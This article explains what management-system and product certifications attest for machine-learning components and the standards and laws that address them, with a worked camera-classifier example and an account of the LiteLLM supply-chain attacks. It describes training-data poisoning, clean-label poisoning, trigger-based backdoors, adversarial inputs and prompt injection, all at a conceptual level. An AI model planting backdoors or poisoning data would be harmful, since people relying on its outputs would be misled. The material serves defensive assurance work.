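# Cybersecurity certification of management processes for machine-learning components, including training-data poisoning

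## Management-system certification and learned components

In cybersecurity certification, an independent organisation examines something against published requirements and attests in writing that it meets them. *What is certification?* (2021), an explainer from the International Accreditation Forum, repeats the ISO/IEC 17000 definition, under which certification may relate to products, processes, systems or persons. Many of the certificates that companies show their customers relate to management systems. They attest that the company runs its information security or quality control in an orderly way.

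Some of these companies now sell products that contain learned components. A learned component is a part of a system that gets its behaviour from training on data instead of from rules written by a programmer. Training adds routes of attack that other software does not have. One is training-data poisoning, in which an attacker adds, changes or removes training data to make the trained model behave as the attacker wants.

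### Certificates for processes and certificates for products

A management system is the set of policies, roles, procedures and records by which an organisation controls an activity. For information security, the usual standard is ISO/IEC 27001. A software company that wants a certificate hires a certification body, an independent organisation whose auditors check whether the company has the procedures the standard requires and whether staff follow them. This is called a process audit. For example, the auditors might ask how the company removes a departing employee's access to its servers, then ask for the record of the last time it did so. They are not required to examine the internals of the company's software.

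Certification bodies work under ISO/IEC 17021-1. According to the catalogue entry *Conformity assessment requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of management systems*, from the British standards body BSI Group, certification under the standard demonstrates that a management system conforms to the specified requirements, can consistently achieve the organisation's stated policy and objectives, and has been put into effect. Each organisation sets its own policy and objectives, so two companies with the same certificate may have rather different aims.

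Bureau Veritas, a large certification body, tells its clients, including holders of ISO 27001 certificates, that the certification mark covers their management system, not their products. Clients who show the mark beside a product on a web page may have to add a statement saying so. IAF and ISO's *Expected outcomes for certification to ISO 22000*, on food safety, likewise warns that products from a certified company may still need to be recalled.

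Such certificates are still relevant to products. IAF and ISO's *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, on the general standard for quality management, expects a certified organisation to consistently provide products that meet customer and legal requirements. It adds that certification does not ensure that every product conforms, and that the product itself is not certified. The claim is therefore that good procedures should make good products more likely. The text dates from July 2009, according to ANAB's *Expected Outcomes of Accredited Certification*, and IAF's *Expected outcomes of management systems certification* (2019) announced a joint document that replaced it.

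Product evaluation, by contrast, covers one product in a stated version and configuration. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, BSI (2025), which is unrelated to the British BSI Group, certified BlackBerry UEM, a program companies use to manage employees' phones. An approved laboratory had evaluated it under the Common Criteria, an international framework also published as ISO/IEC 15408. The certificate runs until September 2030 and applies only to the stated version and release in its evaluated configuration. BSI's *Certification of products* explains that a product certificate confirms that a version has functional and security properties the parties specified beforehand in documents such as a security target, so its scope is also narrow. ELOT's *prEN ISO/IEC 15408-1*, a draft of the framework's first part from the Greek standards body, cautions buyers that an evaluation is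 meaningful only for the properties examined and the methods used.

Product and management-system certification overlap somewhat. The BlackBerry evaluation included a requirement on how the developer handles reports of security flaws, a procedural matter, and BSI concedes that the trustworthiness of a manufacturer's staff is a precondition it cannot verify. The evaluation's finding still concerns a product, and it lapses if that product changes. CC Users Forum's *What happens when a certified product changes?* gives the example of an update from version 1.0 to 1.0.1, after which the certificate does not apply to the new version, though a procedure called Assurance Continuity can accommodate changes. A management-system certificate is not tied to a product version and can remain valid through any number of releases.

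### How a learned component is made

Suppose a supplier of car cameras builds a small image classifier. Its input is a 32-by-32-pixel colour picture, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, or 3,072 numbers in all. Its output is one of four labels: stop sign, speed-limit sign, other sign, or no sign.

The supplier first collects pictures, some of them from its own test cars. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, observe that most organisations rely on public or commercial datasets because gathering and labelling enough data is too difficult and expensive. Annotators, often employees of another firm, then give each picture one of the four labels. A program crops the pictures, shrinks them to the right size and evens out their brightness, a step known as preprocessing.

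Training comes next. The classifier is a formula *f* with a large number of adjustable numbers in it, its parameters, written together as θ. Given *n* labelled pictures (*x*₁, *y*₁), …, (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ), where *x* is the picture and *y* its label, the training program looks for values of θ that make the average loss small:

L(θ) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ ℓ( *f*(*x*ᵢ; θ), *y*ᵢ )

ℓ is a penalty, near zero where the output agrees with the label and large where it does not. The program typically starts from arbitrary or borrowed values of θ, finds a small change that would lower the average penalty, makes that change, and repeats the step many thousands of times. The finished classifier's output for a red octagon depends on the pictures, the labels and this search, not on a rule an engineer wrote about octagons or the colour red.

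To test the result, the supplier runs the classifier on labelled pictures that it kept out of training and counts the errors. Two common figures are precision, the share of "stop sign" outputs that are right, and recall, the share of actual stop signs that the classifier finds. Deployment often changes the model again. The chip in a camera is weaker than the machines used for training, so engineers may store each parameter in 8 bits instead of 32. The model in the car then has different parameter values from the one that came out of training, so a careful supplier tests it again.

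Later, a new sign design or a new lens makes the incoming pictures drift from those in the training set. The supplier then collects more pictures, retrains the classifier, and repeats the sequence. Under the Common Criteria rule about versions, each retrained classifier would count as a changed product, even though nobody had edited the code.

### What "recognise stop signs" leaves open

A specification states what a component must do, precisely enough to decide whether a given behaviour is correct. For a program that reports whether a year in the Gregorian calendar is a leap year, one sentence determines the correct answer for every year: a leap year must be divisible by 4 and, if it is divisible by 100, also by 400.

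A supplier's requirement for a classifier might be "recognise stop signs". Two competent engineers could still disagree about the right label when snow covers the lower half of a sign, when a stop sign appears in an advertisement on the side of a bus, or when a road worker carries one to his van under his arm. They could also disagree when a sign is visible only from behind, as a grey octagon, or is so far away that it fills four pixels. The requirement does not specify the right label in these cases, partly because it is unclear what the label is for. The label could mean that a stop sign is in view or that the driver has to stop, and the sign under the worker's arm is a stop sign only in the first sense.

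The supplier can tighten the wording, for example by requiring the label "stop sign" for any upright, regulation sign that faces the camera, is at least half visible and measures at least eight pixels across. This settles the cases of the bus and the worker, but someone must still judge what counts as half visible, and new cases keep turning up, such as a genuine sign that a householder has put at the end of his own drive. In practice the annotators decide the doubtful cases, and their labels serve as the specification for the few pictures they saw. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, so there are 256³⁰⁷² possible pictures, a figure of 7,399 digits. Nearly all of them are noise that no camera would record, but the rest are still far too many for anyone to label or test.

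In *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, written for ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023) point out that the larger input space of machine learning makes exhaustive testing difficult, and that small changes in the input can produce large changes in the output. They add that no such system achieves both perfect precision and perfect recall, so its developers have to give up some of one for the other. A requirement such as "recognise stop signs" does not specify which to favour.

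Even an incomplete specification determines the right output for many inputs. A sharp daylight photograph of a stop sign at a junction has one right label, and every engineer will call "speed-limit sign" an error. The standard examples of attacks on classifiers are of this kind, so engineers can often recognise a successful attack without a full specification. The incompleteness is a bigger problem for the reasoning behind the management standards. In their text on ISO 9001, IAF and ISO expect a certified organisation to ensure that someone has specified the product's characteristics, and then to monitor and control them. The supplier of a classifier can do this for the clear cases and for error rates on a chosen set of test pictures, but it has no defined characteristic to control for the remaining pictures.

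### Where attacks enter the sequence

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the American standards institute NIST, classifies attacks partly by whether the attacker acts during training or after deployment.

Training-data poisoning belongs to the first stage. It can enter when the supplier collects pictures, when annotators label them, during preprocessing, and at every retraining. The attacker alters the pairs (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) but not the training program. The aim may be to make the classifier perform worse on everything or give wrong outputs on a few chosen pictures. The crudest method is to flip labels. In clean-label poisoning the attacker has no control over the labels and alters only the pictures, so an inspector who compares each picture with its label may find nothing wrong. Vassilev and colleagues reserve the term model poisoning for attacks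 in which the attacker controls the model and alters θ directly.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. In Smith and Ingram's example, the attacker adds pictures of stop signs with a small yellow square to the training set and labels them "speed limit". The trained model handles ordinary stop signs correctly but mislabels those with the square. To use this backdoor, the attacker must both poison the training data and stick a square on a real sign. Ordinary testing will probably miss the backdoor because the test pictures are unlikely to contain the trigger. Someone who can change the training code or the model's parameters can also plant a backdoor without poisoning the data.

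Adversarial-input attacks take place after deployment. The attacker leaves the parameters θ unchanged and crafts the input *x*, for example by adding a faint pattern to a picture of a stop sign so that the classifier mislabels it although a person sees no difference. The attack exploits a weakness that arose during training without anyone planting it. For language models, the category also includes prompt injection, in which text from an untrusted source reaches the model alongside the designer's instructions and causes it not to follow them.

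The remaining threat is supply-chain compromise. A model's supply chain consists of the outside datasets, pre-trained models, software libraries and services used to build it, and an attacker can compromise any of these before the supplier receives it. A compromised component can enter at almost any stage: a purchased dataset at collection, a downloaded model when its parameters are used as the starting values of θ, a library at training, or a conversion tool at deployment. Supply-chain compromise overlaps with the other categories because a purchased dataset may contain poisoned pictures and a downloaded model may contain a backdoor. A downloaded model may also contain ordinary malware, which runs when an engineer opens the file and need not affect the classifier's outputs.

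### Attacks, accidents and break-ins

A picture of a stop sign labelled "speed-limit sign" in a supplier's dataset may be an annotator's mistake, or someone may have paid the annotator to mislabel it. The record and its contribution to the average loss are the same in both cases, and only intent makes it poisoning. Bezombes and colleagues list both deliberate and unintentional mislabelling among the faults that data-quality procedures should keep out, whereas Vassilev and colleagues exclude plain inaccuracy from their subject. The distinction matters in practice because accidental errors occur where annotators are tired or pictures are confusing, while an attacker picks the records that serve his purpose. A low overall rate of wrong labels is therefore good evidence against sloppy work but rather weak evidence against a small, well-chosen set of poisoned records.

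An ordinary breach also differs in that it can harm the supplier without changing the classifier's outputs. For example, an intruder with a stolen password may copy the disks, possibly including the classifier, or encrypt them for ransom. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms that host a model to conventional cybersecurity. A breach can still be the first step of an attack on the model, because an intruder with permission to write files can change labels or parameters. Smith and Ingram think this is often more practical for an attacker with such access than the mathematical attacks that academic papers describe.

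Other attackers need no access to the supplier's servers. One might post doctored pictures on a public website from which the supplier collects its data, and another might put a sticker on a road sign. The password and permission controls that an information-security audit examines would not stop either attack. Bezombes and colleagues note that compliance with ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001 is a property of the organisation, not of any one system, and that choosing suitable security measures requires analysing the particular system.

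A car maker considering buying the camera will receive the supplier's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate with the offer. The auditors examined the supplier's procedures and may never have run the classifier. What can the car maker conclude about the model from that certificate?

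## How a management-system audit is carried out and what the certificate states

The conclusions the car maker can draw depend partly on which of the supplier's staff the auditors visited. Suppose the supplier has 300 employees. A cloud-services department of 60 runs the portal where car makers download camera software and report faults. A team of 25 in another city collects the pictures, supervises the annotators and trains the classifier on its own servers. The managers seek an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for the cloud-services department only, because its records are in good order and a smaller audit costs less.

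ISO/IEC 42006:2025 adds to the general rules of ISO/IEC 17021-1 for audits under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. India's accreditation board, NABCB, lists the clauses of ISO/IEC 42006 and ISO/IEC 17021-1 in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a checklist it uses to assess certification bodies.

### Scope, risks and the statement of applicability

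The supplier may certify a single department. It proposes a scope, and the certification body sets the scope of the audit after discussing it with the supplier. The certificate's wording must not be misleading or ambiguous, and the supplier must not imply that the certificate covers activities outside the scope. Neither rule requires the supplier to include the training team in the scope.

The department then assesses its risks. It lists the ways in which its information could leak, change without permission or become unavailable, estimates how likely and how harmful each would be, and decides what to do about it. For example, an intruder might steal an administrator's password, so the department requires a second login step. The list covers the finished classifier, which the department stores and sends to customers as a file, but omits poisoned pictures because the pictures belong to the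 training team. Someone might swap the classifier file, so the department compares its checksum, a short number computed from the file's contents, with one that the training team supplies. The checksums will still match if a backdoor entered the classifier earlier, through the pictures.

The department writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it has adopted or excluded, with reasons. It adopts controls on passwords, logging and access to servers. It excludes secure coding because it writes no software, although other people in the company write software every day.

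An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would be harder to confine in this way. Under the ISO/IEC 42006 rules in NABCB's checklist, the certification body must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, and for a classifier these plainly include training. If a service or activity lies partly outside the scope, such as a database shared with another organisation, the client must still address the connection and include it in the risk assessment. However, the supplier could choose a different AI system to certify. If it buys a chatbot to answer questions on the portal, it might seek a certificate for its use of the chatbot. The audit programme has to identify the client's role, and the supplier would then be a customer for AI rather than a producer, so the training team would presumably fall outside the scope again.

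### Stage 1 and stage 2

In stage 1 the auditors mostly read documents to understand how the management system is designed and whether the department is ready for the fuller audit in stage 2. They tell the department about any weakness that could count against it in stage 2, and the department has time to fix it between the stages. The department agrees the dates of the initial audit in advance, learns the auditors' names and may object to any auditor. Certification bodies can make other visits at short notice or unannounced, for example to investigate a complaint.

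In stage 2 the auditors check whether staff do what the documents require. If the department's policy requires a manager to approve every request for access to a server, the auditors will ask to see some of the requests and check for the approvals. NABCB lists interviews, observation of work, and review of documents and records as methods of obtaining information. The list is open-ended, so an auditor could ask to see the classifier run on test pictures, but no clause requires it.

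They cannot usually read every record. Suppose the department handled 1,000 requests last year, 20 of them without approval, and an auditor picks 25 at random. The chance that all 25 are in order is

C(980, 25) / C(1000, 25) ≈ 0.60

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways of choosing *b* records from *a*. The auditor therefore has a 60% chance of missing a fault that affects one request in fifty. If only one request lacked approval, the chance of missing it would be 97.5%. Auditors can do better than this by picking requests that look risky, such as those made at night or by contractors, but an intruder who knows what looks risky can avoid it. At the closing meeting the auditors must tell the client that they saw only a sample and that this introduces some uncertainty. The audit report has to carry a similar disclaimer.

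### Nonconformities and the decision

If the auditor finds a request without approval, he records a nonconformity, which is a failure to meet a stated requirement, and describes the evidence. He is not allowed to suggest a cause or a remedy, because he would then be advising the client whose work he has to judge. The department must find the cause itself and explain what it will do about it.

A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. One missing approval would probably be minor, but a department that had never required approvals would have a major nonconformity. Before granting the certificate, the certification body must verify that the client has corrected any major nonconformity, but it need only accept the client's plan for correcting a minor one. A newly certified department may therefore still have known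 minor nonconformities. If the certification body cannot verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2 before recommending certification.

Someone other than the auditors then makes the certification decision, based on the audit report and the client's responses. That person normally has not visited the department.

### The certificate and the next three years

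The certificate names the supplier, the standard, the covered sites, the scope and the expiry date. In this example, the scope might be "operation of the customer portal". The certificate does not mention the training team, because it only has to list what the audit covered. A purchasing manager at the car maker who sees the supplier's name above "ISO/IEC 27001" could easily assume that the certificate covers the whole company.

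The car maker can ask the certification body for the certificate's status and scope, which the body must provide except in unusual cases such as a security concern. The audit findings are confidential, so the car maker has to ask the supplier for them, along with the statement of applicability. If the supplier agrees, the car maker will learn how the department controls access to the portal and checks the classifier file on arrival, but nothing about who could have changed the training pictures.

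Certification normally runs in three-year cycles. If the supplier receives its certificate on 1 March 2027, the first surveillance audit must take place within twelve months, a second follows in 2029, and the supplier needs a recertification audit before the certificate expires in 2030. A surveillance audit can be narrower than the initial audit, but according to NABCB it must cover, among other things, internal audits, complaints, changes, and the client's action on earlier nonconformities. The recertification audit covers the whole system again.

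Between audits, the supplier must promptly tell the certification body about anything that may affect the management system's ability to meet the standard. The examples in ISO/IEC 17021-1 include a change of ownership, new key managers, a new site and major changes to processes. They do not include retraining a model, so a supplier might retrain its classifier every month without reporting it.

If a client persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, the certification body must suspend the certificate. If the client does not fix the problem in time, the body must withdraw the certificate or reduce its scope. A security incident does not by itself trigger these measures, since the client may have failed to meet the requirements, or an attacker may have got past controls that staff were following correctly.

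### Additional rules for auditors of AI management systems

ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025, partly because an auditor who has spent a career on password policies may not know what to ask a team that trains models. The standard requires auditors to have at least four years of full-time practical work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI systems. They also need 24 hours of training and recent experience of auditing management systems. Every member of the audit team must be able to apply knowledge of artificial intelligence, but the members may divide the technical knowledge of the client's field between them. For the camera supplier, the certification body might define that field as computer vision for automated vehicles.

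One year of work related to AI systems could be spent managing a chatbot project, so the requirement does not guarantee familiarity with image classifiers or attacks on them. Team leaders ordinarily need experience from at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but for up to two years after the year of publication, three ISO/IEC 27001 audits can take their place. This concession is understandable, since few people could have audited many AI management systems by 2025, but it means that some early audits may have leaders whose experience is mainly in conventional information security.

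The impartiality rules are stricter. A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. It may not carry out their internal audits, even if it calls them inspections or assessments, and it may not outsource the certification audit to another organisation. It may teach a public course if it gives only generic, publicly available information. These rules remove some obvious conflicts of interest, but the client still chooses the certification body and pays its fees. Because of this kind of pressure, the general standard requires certification bodies to assess whether their finances compromise their impartiality.

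Audit time also matters, because an auditor with two days will read fewer records than one with six. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certification body sets the time for each client by considering factors such as the number of sites, the complexity of the system, outsourced work and the risks of the client's products. ISO/IEC 42006 adds a binding annex for the calculation. The certification body can divide the time among the auditors but cannot reduce the total. It must add time, where necessary, to evaluate the client's response to each nonconformity.

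Before the audit, the client must report any relevant information that it cannot show the auditors because it is confidential or sensitive. ISO gives source code and raw data as examples. The certification body then decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without that information. If it cannot, the audit cannot begin until the client arranges access. The camera supplier could have a good reason to withhold its training pictures, since they might show faces and number plates. If the certification body decided that it could audit adequately without them, the supplier could receive a certificate although no auditor had looked at any of the pictures. The certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, and must identify the version of the statement of applicability on which it is based.

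### SOC 2 reports

American companies often offer a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report instead of, or as well as, an ISO certificate. An independent accountant examines the company's controls and gives an opinion on them in the report. According to the technology news site TechInformed, the American accountants' institute AICPA describes a SOC 2 examination as covering controls relevant to security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. The report is an attestation and not a certificate, although companies often call themselves "SOC 2 certified".

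In a Type I report, the accountant considers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period. LLM Gateway, a company that sells access to language models, draws the same distinction when announcing its own Type II report. In a Type I report on the cloud-services department, the accountant might find that the department had a procedure for approving access to servers on 1 June. For a Type II report covering June to November, the accountant would also test a sample of the requests made in those months. If the department wrote a good procedure in May but ignored it from July, it could pass the Type I examination but should have trouble with the Type II examination.

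A Type II report gives a buyer more detail than an ISO certificate because it describes the controls, the accountant's tests and the results, but its scope can be just as narrow. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* (2026), a legal commentary, advises buyers to check whether the report covers the systems they depend on, how old the test period is, what has changed since, and whether the auditor had a conflict of interest. A report on the camera supplier's portal could leave out the training servers, and even a report that included them would cover access, changes and backups more than the classifier's answers.

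### Comparing the incidents of certified and uncertified organisations

Comparing incidents at certified and uncertified organisations does not reliably show whether certification improves security. Organisations choose whether to apply, and those that apply may differ from the rest in ways that affect their security.

Suppose careful firms have a 4% chance of a serious incident each year, careless firms have a 12% chance, and certification makes no difference to either. If 80% of certified firms are careful, but only 40% of uncertified ones, the incident rate will be 5.6% among certified firms and 8.8% among uncertified ones. A researcher comparing the two groups would find that certified firms had an incident rate about a third lower, even though certification had prevented nothing. An insurer comparing their claims would face the same problem. It might still use the figures to set premiums,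 since a certificate would be a sign of a careful firm, but it could not conclude from them that getting certified would make a careless firm safer.

Selection can also work the other way, because a careless firm may want a certificate to reassure its customers, while a careful firm with a good reputation may feel no need of one. Economists call this adverse selection. If auditors often fail to tell the two apart, the proportions in the example could be reversed, and the certified group would have the higher incident rate. Firms that hold valuable data are also more likely both to attract attackers and to have customers who demand certificates, which would again make certification look harmful.

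A better study would follow the same firms before and after certification and compare them with similar firms that applied later. Even then, a firm that introduces incident reporting to pass an audit may record more incidents only because it has started counting them. The researcher would also need to know each certificate's scope. A break-in at the camera supplier's training servers should not count as a failure of the certified department, but a database that lists incidents by company name would probably record it as an incident at a certified firm.

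### The Delve allegations and the attacks on LiteLLM

A dispute in 2026 also raised the possibility that some audits were not genuine. It concerned Delve, a start-up that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 audits, and one of its customers, LiteLLM. LiteLLM makes a gateway, which is software that lets a company's programs send requests to more than 100 AI models.

On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM's software on PyPI, the public index from which programmers download Python packages. The versions collected passwords, keys and other credentials, and were available for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). PyPI (2026) traced the attack to a LiteLLM access token exposed through Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had already compromised. LiteLLM also blamed Trivy in its *Security Townhall Updates*, explaining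 that the scanner ran in the automated system that builds and publishes its software. TechInformed reports that the company named three weaknesses: it had not restricted the scanner to a known version, its build steps shared one environment, and it stored long-lived release credentials in that environment.

At the time, LiteLLM's website described the company as SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certified. TechInformed cites a TechCrunch report that Delve had handled the certification work. Digital Today, a Korean news site, adds that LiteLLM had hired Delve twice for this work.

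The allegations against Delve had appeared a few days before the attack. In *Delve*, the anonymous writer DeepDelver (2026) accused the company of faking evidence, writing auditors' conclusions for them, and using audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, a blog post from a company that sells compliance services, says the accusations drew on a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of confidential draft reports, some containing conclusions written in advance. The number of documents alone does not prove fraud, because a compliance company might legitimately give auditors a template. It would matter whether the auditors did their own tests before signing. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) also treats the claims as allegations, and warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may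 themselves face liability.

Delve denies the accusations. According to TechInformed, the company replied on 20 March that it does not conduct audits or issue fake SOC 2 reports. It said that only independent licensed auditors issue the final reports, and that customers may use their own auditor or choose one from Delve's network. On 24 March it offered customers free re-audits and penetration tests, in which security specialists try to break into a system.

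The attack on LiteLLM is established, but it is weak evidence for the allegations, because a company with a genuine certificate can also run a compromised scanner. If the release pipeline was in scope, an honest and thorough auditor might have objected to the long-lived credentials, but might also have missed them or judged them acceptable.

In response, LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, announced on 30 March in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company would recertify for both SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 with Vanta, another compliance company, and was looking for independent auditors. LiteLLM also rebuilt its release pipeline. *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*, which LiteLLM (2026) lists under 8 September, says that an independent auditor validated the work and that the recertification is complete, but it does not mention ISO 27001.

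Six weeks later, on 21 October, attackers compromised the release pipeline again. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the malicious version stayed on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes, and that this time the company's public container images (ready-to-run copies of the software) also contained it. Customers who used LiteLLM's private registry were not affected. Jensen, Dholakia and colleagues (2026) later acknowledged that LiteLLM's own pipeline had built, signed and published the malicious version, and that the improvements they made after March had not prevented it.

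According to the company's early explanation, which it later described as partly inaccurate or incomplete, the attacker used three engineers' accounts: one to change the pipeline and start the release, another to approve it, and a third to delete records of what had happened. If this is right, the release had an approval on file from a second engineer's account, and an auditor who checked only that each release had such an approval would have found nothing wrong.

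The September report may still be accurate despite the October attack. It necessarily covered an earlier period, and an accountant can correctly find that staff followed a control that an attacker later defeats. The October attack does make it harder to blame the March attack on Delve, since a similar attack succeeded after LiteLLM had changed both its compliance company and its pipeline. In both attacks, the reported malware targeted credentials, not training data. Still, a camera supplier that installed either version on its training servers could have lost the passwords that protect its pictures and models, whatever certificates it or LiteLLM held.

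## What standards and laws ask about machine-learning components

Suppose the camera supplier extends the scope of its certificate to the team that trains the classifier. The auditors now visit that team, but they can record a nonconformity only if the supplier fails to meet a stated requirement. If the standard requires a record of where each batch of pictures came from, a missing record is a nonconformity, but an auditor who only suspects that somebody has poisoned the pictures may have no requirement to cite.

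The relevant standards and laws differ in four ways. Some mention poisoning, adversarial inputs or model suppliers by name, while others contain general rules that a company may or may not apply to its models. Most require procedures, such as a method for choosing datasets, but a few require a result, such as a model that resists attack. Either an independent body or the company itself may check compliance. Some standards are voluntary, and a company can ignore those unless a customer or a law requires them.

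In the table, "prEN" marks a draft European standard. A notified body is an independent organisation that an EU member state has designated to assess products under EU law.

| Text | Poisoning, adversarial inputs, model suppliers | Procedure or measured result | Who checks | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001, Annex A | Names neither attack; general supplier controls | Procedures | Certification body | No |
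| ISO/IEC 42001, Annex A | Names neither attack; controls on data and suppliers | Procedures, with criteria the company sets | Certification body | No |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | All three | Mostly procedures; tests without a pass mark | Assessment companion still in development in January 2026 | No |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Data and model poisoning, evasion, prompt injection | Guidance only | Nobody | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 15(5) | Both attacks, and tampering with pre-trained components | A result, without a threshold | Provider or notified body | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
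| EU AI Act, Article 17 | Names neither attack; data-management procedures | Procedures | Provider or notified body | Yes, same dates |
| prEN 18282 | Both attacks, and tampering with pre-trained components | Procedures and tests | Nobody yet | No, a draft |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Both attacks, in a recital; checks on bought components | Product and process requirements | Manufacturer or notified body | Yes, mainly from December 2027 |
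| NIST Cyber AI Profile | All three | Outcomes for the organisation to pursue | Nobody | No, a draft in December 2025 |
| US defence act, section 1513 | Poisoning, tampering and supply-chain risks | Left to a future framework | Left to the framework | On contractors, once in their contracts |

None of the laws in the table sets a numerical limit, such as the maximum share of stop signs that an attacker may get the classifier to misread. Chinese rules on generative AI set pass rates for samples of training data, but these concern unlawful content, not poisoning.

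### The ISO management standards

Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 lists 93 controls on subjects such as access rights, malware, suppliers, software development and changes to systems. None of them mentions poisoned data, adversarial inputs or models, but they can still protect a model. For example, the access-rights controls limit who can edit the training pictures, and the supplier controls require the company to manage the security risks of what it buys, which could include a pre-trained model.

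Whether a general control applies to the classifier depends partly on how the camera supplier describes its work. ISO/IEC 27001 has a control on managing changes to systems. If the supplier treats each retraining as a change, the auditors can ask who approved it and which tests preceded it. If the supplier treats new pictures as routine data and new parameters as routine output, it may have no approvals to show, and the auditors would have to argue that the control applies. The supplier also sets its own criteria for accepting a risk, so if it lists poisoning, judges it unlikely and accepts it, it has followed the procedure, though an experienced auditor might challenge the judgement.

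ISO/IEC 42001 covers training data more directly. Its Annex A has controls on how a company acquires data, what quality it requires, how it prepares the data, and how it records provenance, meaning where the data came from and what was done to it. The supplier would need a documented process for recording the provenance of its pictures. These records would help an investigator trace a bad batch, but they can be accurate even when the data is poisoned. For example, a record that the pictures were bought from the annotation firm on 3 May would still be true if someone at the firm had changed the labels the day before.

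The supplier control in ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to have a process for ensuring that the products and services it buys fit its approach to responsible AI. The testing control requires the company to define measures for verifying and validating the system and to specify criteria for using them. That control's wording would allow the camera supplier to require 98% precision and 95% recall on its ordinary test pictures and never try an adversarial input, so the auditors would have to find fault with the risk assessment instead.

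### ETSI EN 304 223

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from one of Europe's three official standards organisations, deals directly with attacks on models. It has 13 principles, each divided into numbered provisions that use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

Provision 5.2.1-4.1 covers training data and other inputs. It requires developers and those who control the data to "apply checks and sanitisation to data and inputs when designing the model". They must repeat this when they revise the model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. What they do may depend on their access to the data and where it is stored. The provision does not specify the checks, so either a search for duplicate files or a statistical search for backdoors might satisfy it.

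Provision 5.2.4-2 applies to training data from public sources. Developers must record where such data came from, how they got it and how the model uses it, because anyone who finds poison in the data will probably do so only once the model is trained. A further provision recommends recording at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection. If a researcher later reports that someone doctored the pictures on a website in June, the camera supplier can check whether it collected pictures there that month. The record does not prevent poisoning and will not reveal it without such a report. Pictures from the supplier's own test cars fall outside this provision, although provision 5.1.2-3 still requires an audit trail for the datasets.

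ETSI's rules on suppliers are stricter than those in the ISO standards. A company must assess the AI-specific risks of any external component it uses. If a system operator, the company that puts the model to use, chooses a poorly documented or secured model, it must be able to justify the choice in writing, for example by showing that no other supplier offered the component. Provision 5.2.3-3 also requires developers and operators to "re-run evaluations on released models that they intend on using". If the camera supplier downloads a pre-trained model, it cannot just repeat the publisher's figures. However, re-running an ordinary accuracy test will miss most backdoors.

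Provision 5.2.5-1 requires developers to ensure that released models "have been tested as part of a security assessment process". The standard only recommends that they use independent testers with relevant skills, and that they treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. A supplier that met the other requirements could therefore claim conformity even if its own engineers did all the testing and did not repeat it after the last major update.

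ETSI also requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems are designed "to withstand adversarial AI attacks". This requirement would be demanding on its own, because researchers can make most image classifiers fail with a suitable attack, but provision 5.1.3-1.3 lets operators choose controls after considering "the cost of implementation in line with their corporate risk tolerance". If one operator accepts a classifier that an attacker can fool on 5% of stop signs, and another, with a smaller budget and more tolerance for risk, accepts 40%, both may have followed the provision. An assessor could criticise the second operator's reasoning, but the standard gives no figure to compare with the 40%.

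The European standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse ETSI's EN 304 223 as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standards. This duty does not apply to companies that build models. The Estonian catalogue entry for EN 304 223 lists no EU directive or regulation, so conformity does not bring the legal benefit that some European standards carry. ETSI's companion document, TS 104 216, is meant to guide assessors who evaluate systems against the standard's provisions. According to a January 2026 notice on the British news service Wired-Gov, TS 104 216 was still in development, and the British government would soon align its code of practice on AI cybersecurity with EN 304 223.

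ISO and IEC published a broader guide, *Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (ISO/IEC 27090), on 14 October 2026. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a commentary by a consultancy, counts at least a dozen threats in the guide, including poisoning, evasion and prompt injection, with about a page of advice on each. It criticises the guide for largely disregarding accidents and attacks by insiders, which would include a bribed annotator if annotators count as insiders. The guide sets no requirements, so a company cannot be certified against it. An auditor could still use it to ask why a company's risk assessment left out a well-known attack.

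### Article 15(5) of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on providers of high-risk AI systems. A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. High-risk systems include those for certain sensitive uses, listed in Annex III of the Act, and safety components in products such as medical devices. Annex III covers safety components used in managing road traffic, so if the camera supplier adapted its classifier for a road authority to use as one, the adapted version would probably be high-risk.

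Article 15(5) requires the system to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance. The provider's technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks on the training data, attacks on pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, confidentiality attacks and flaws in the model. Article 15(5) names the main attacks on learned components more clearly than any other binding text in the table.

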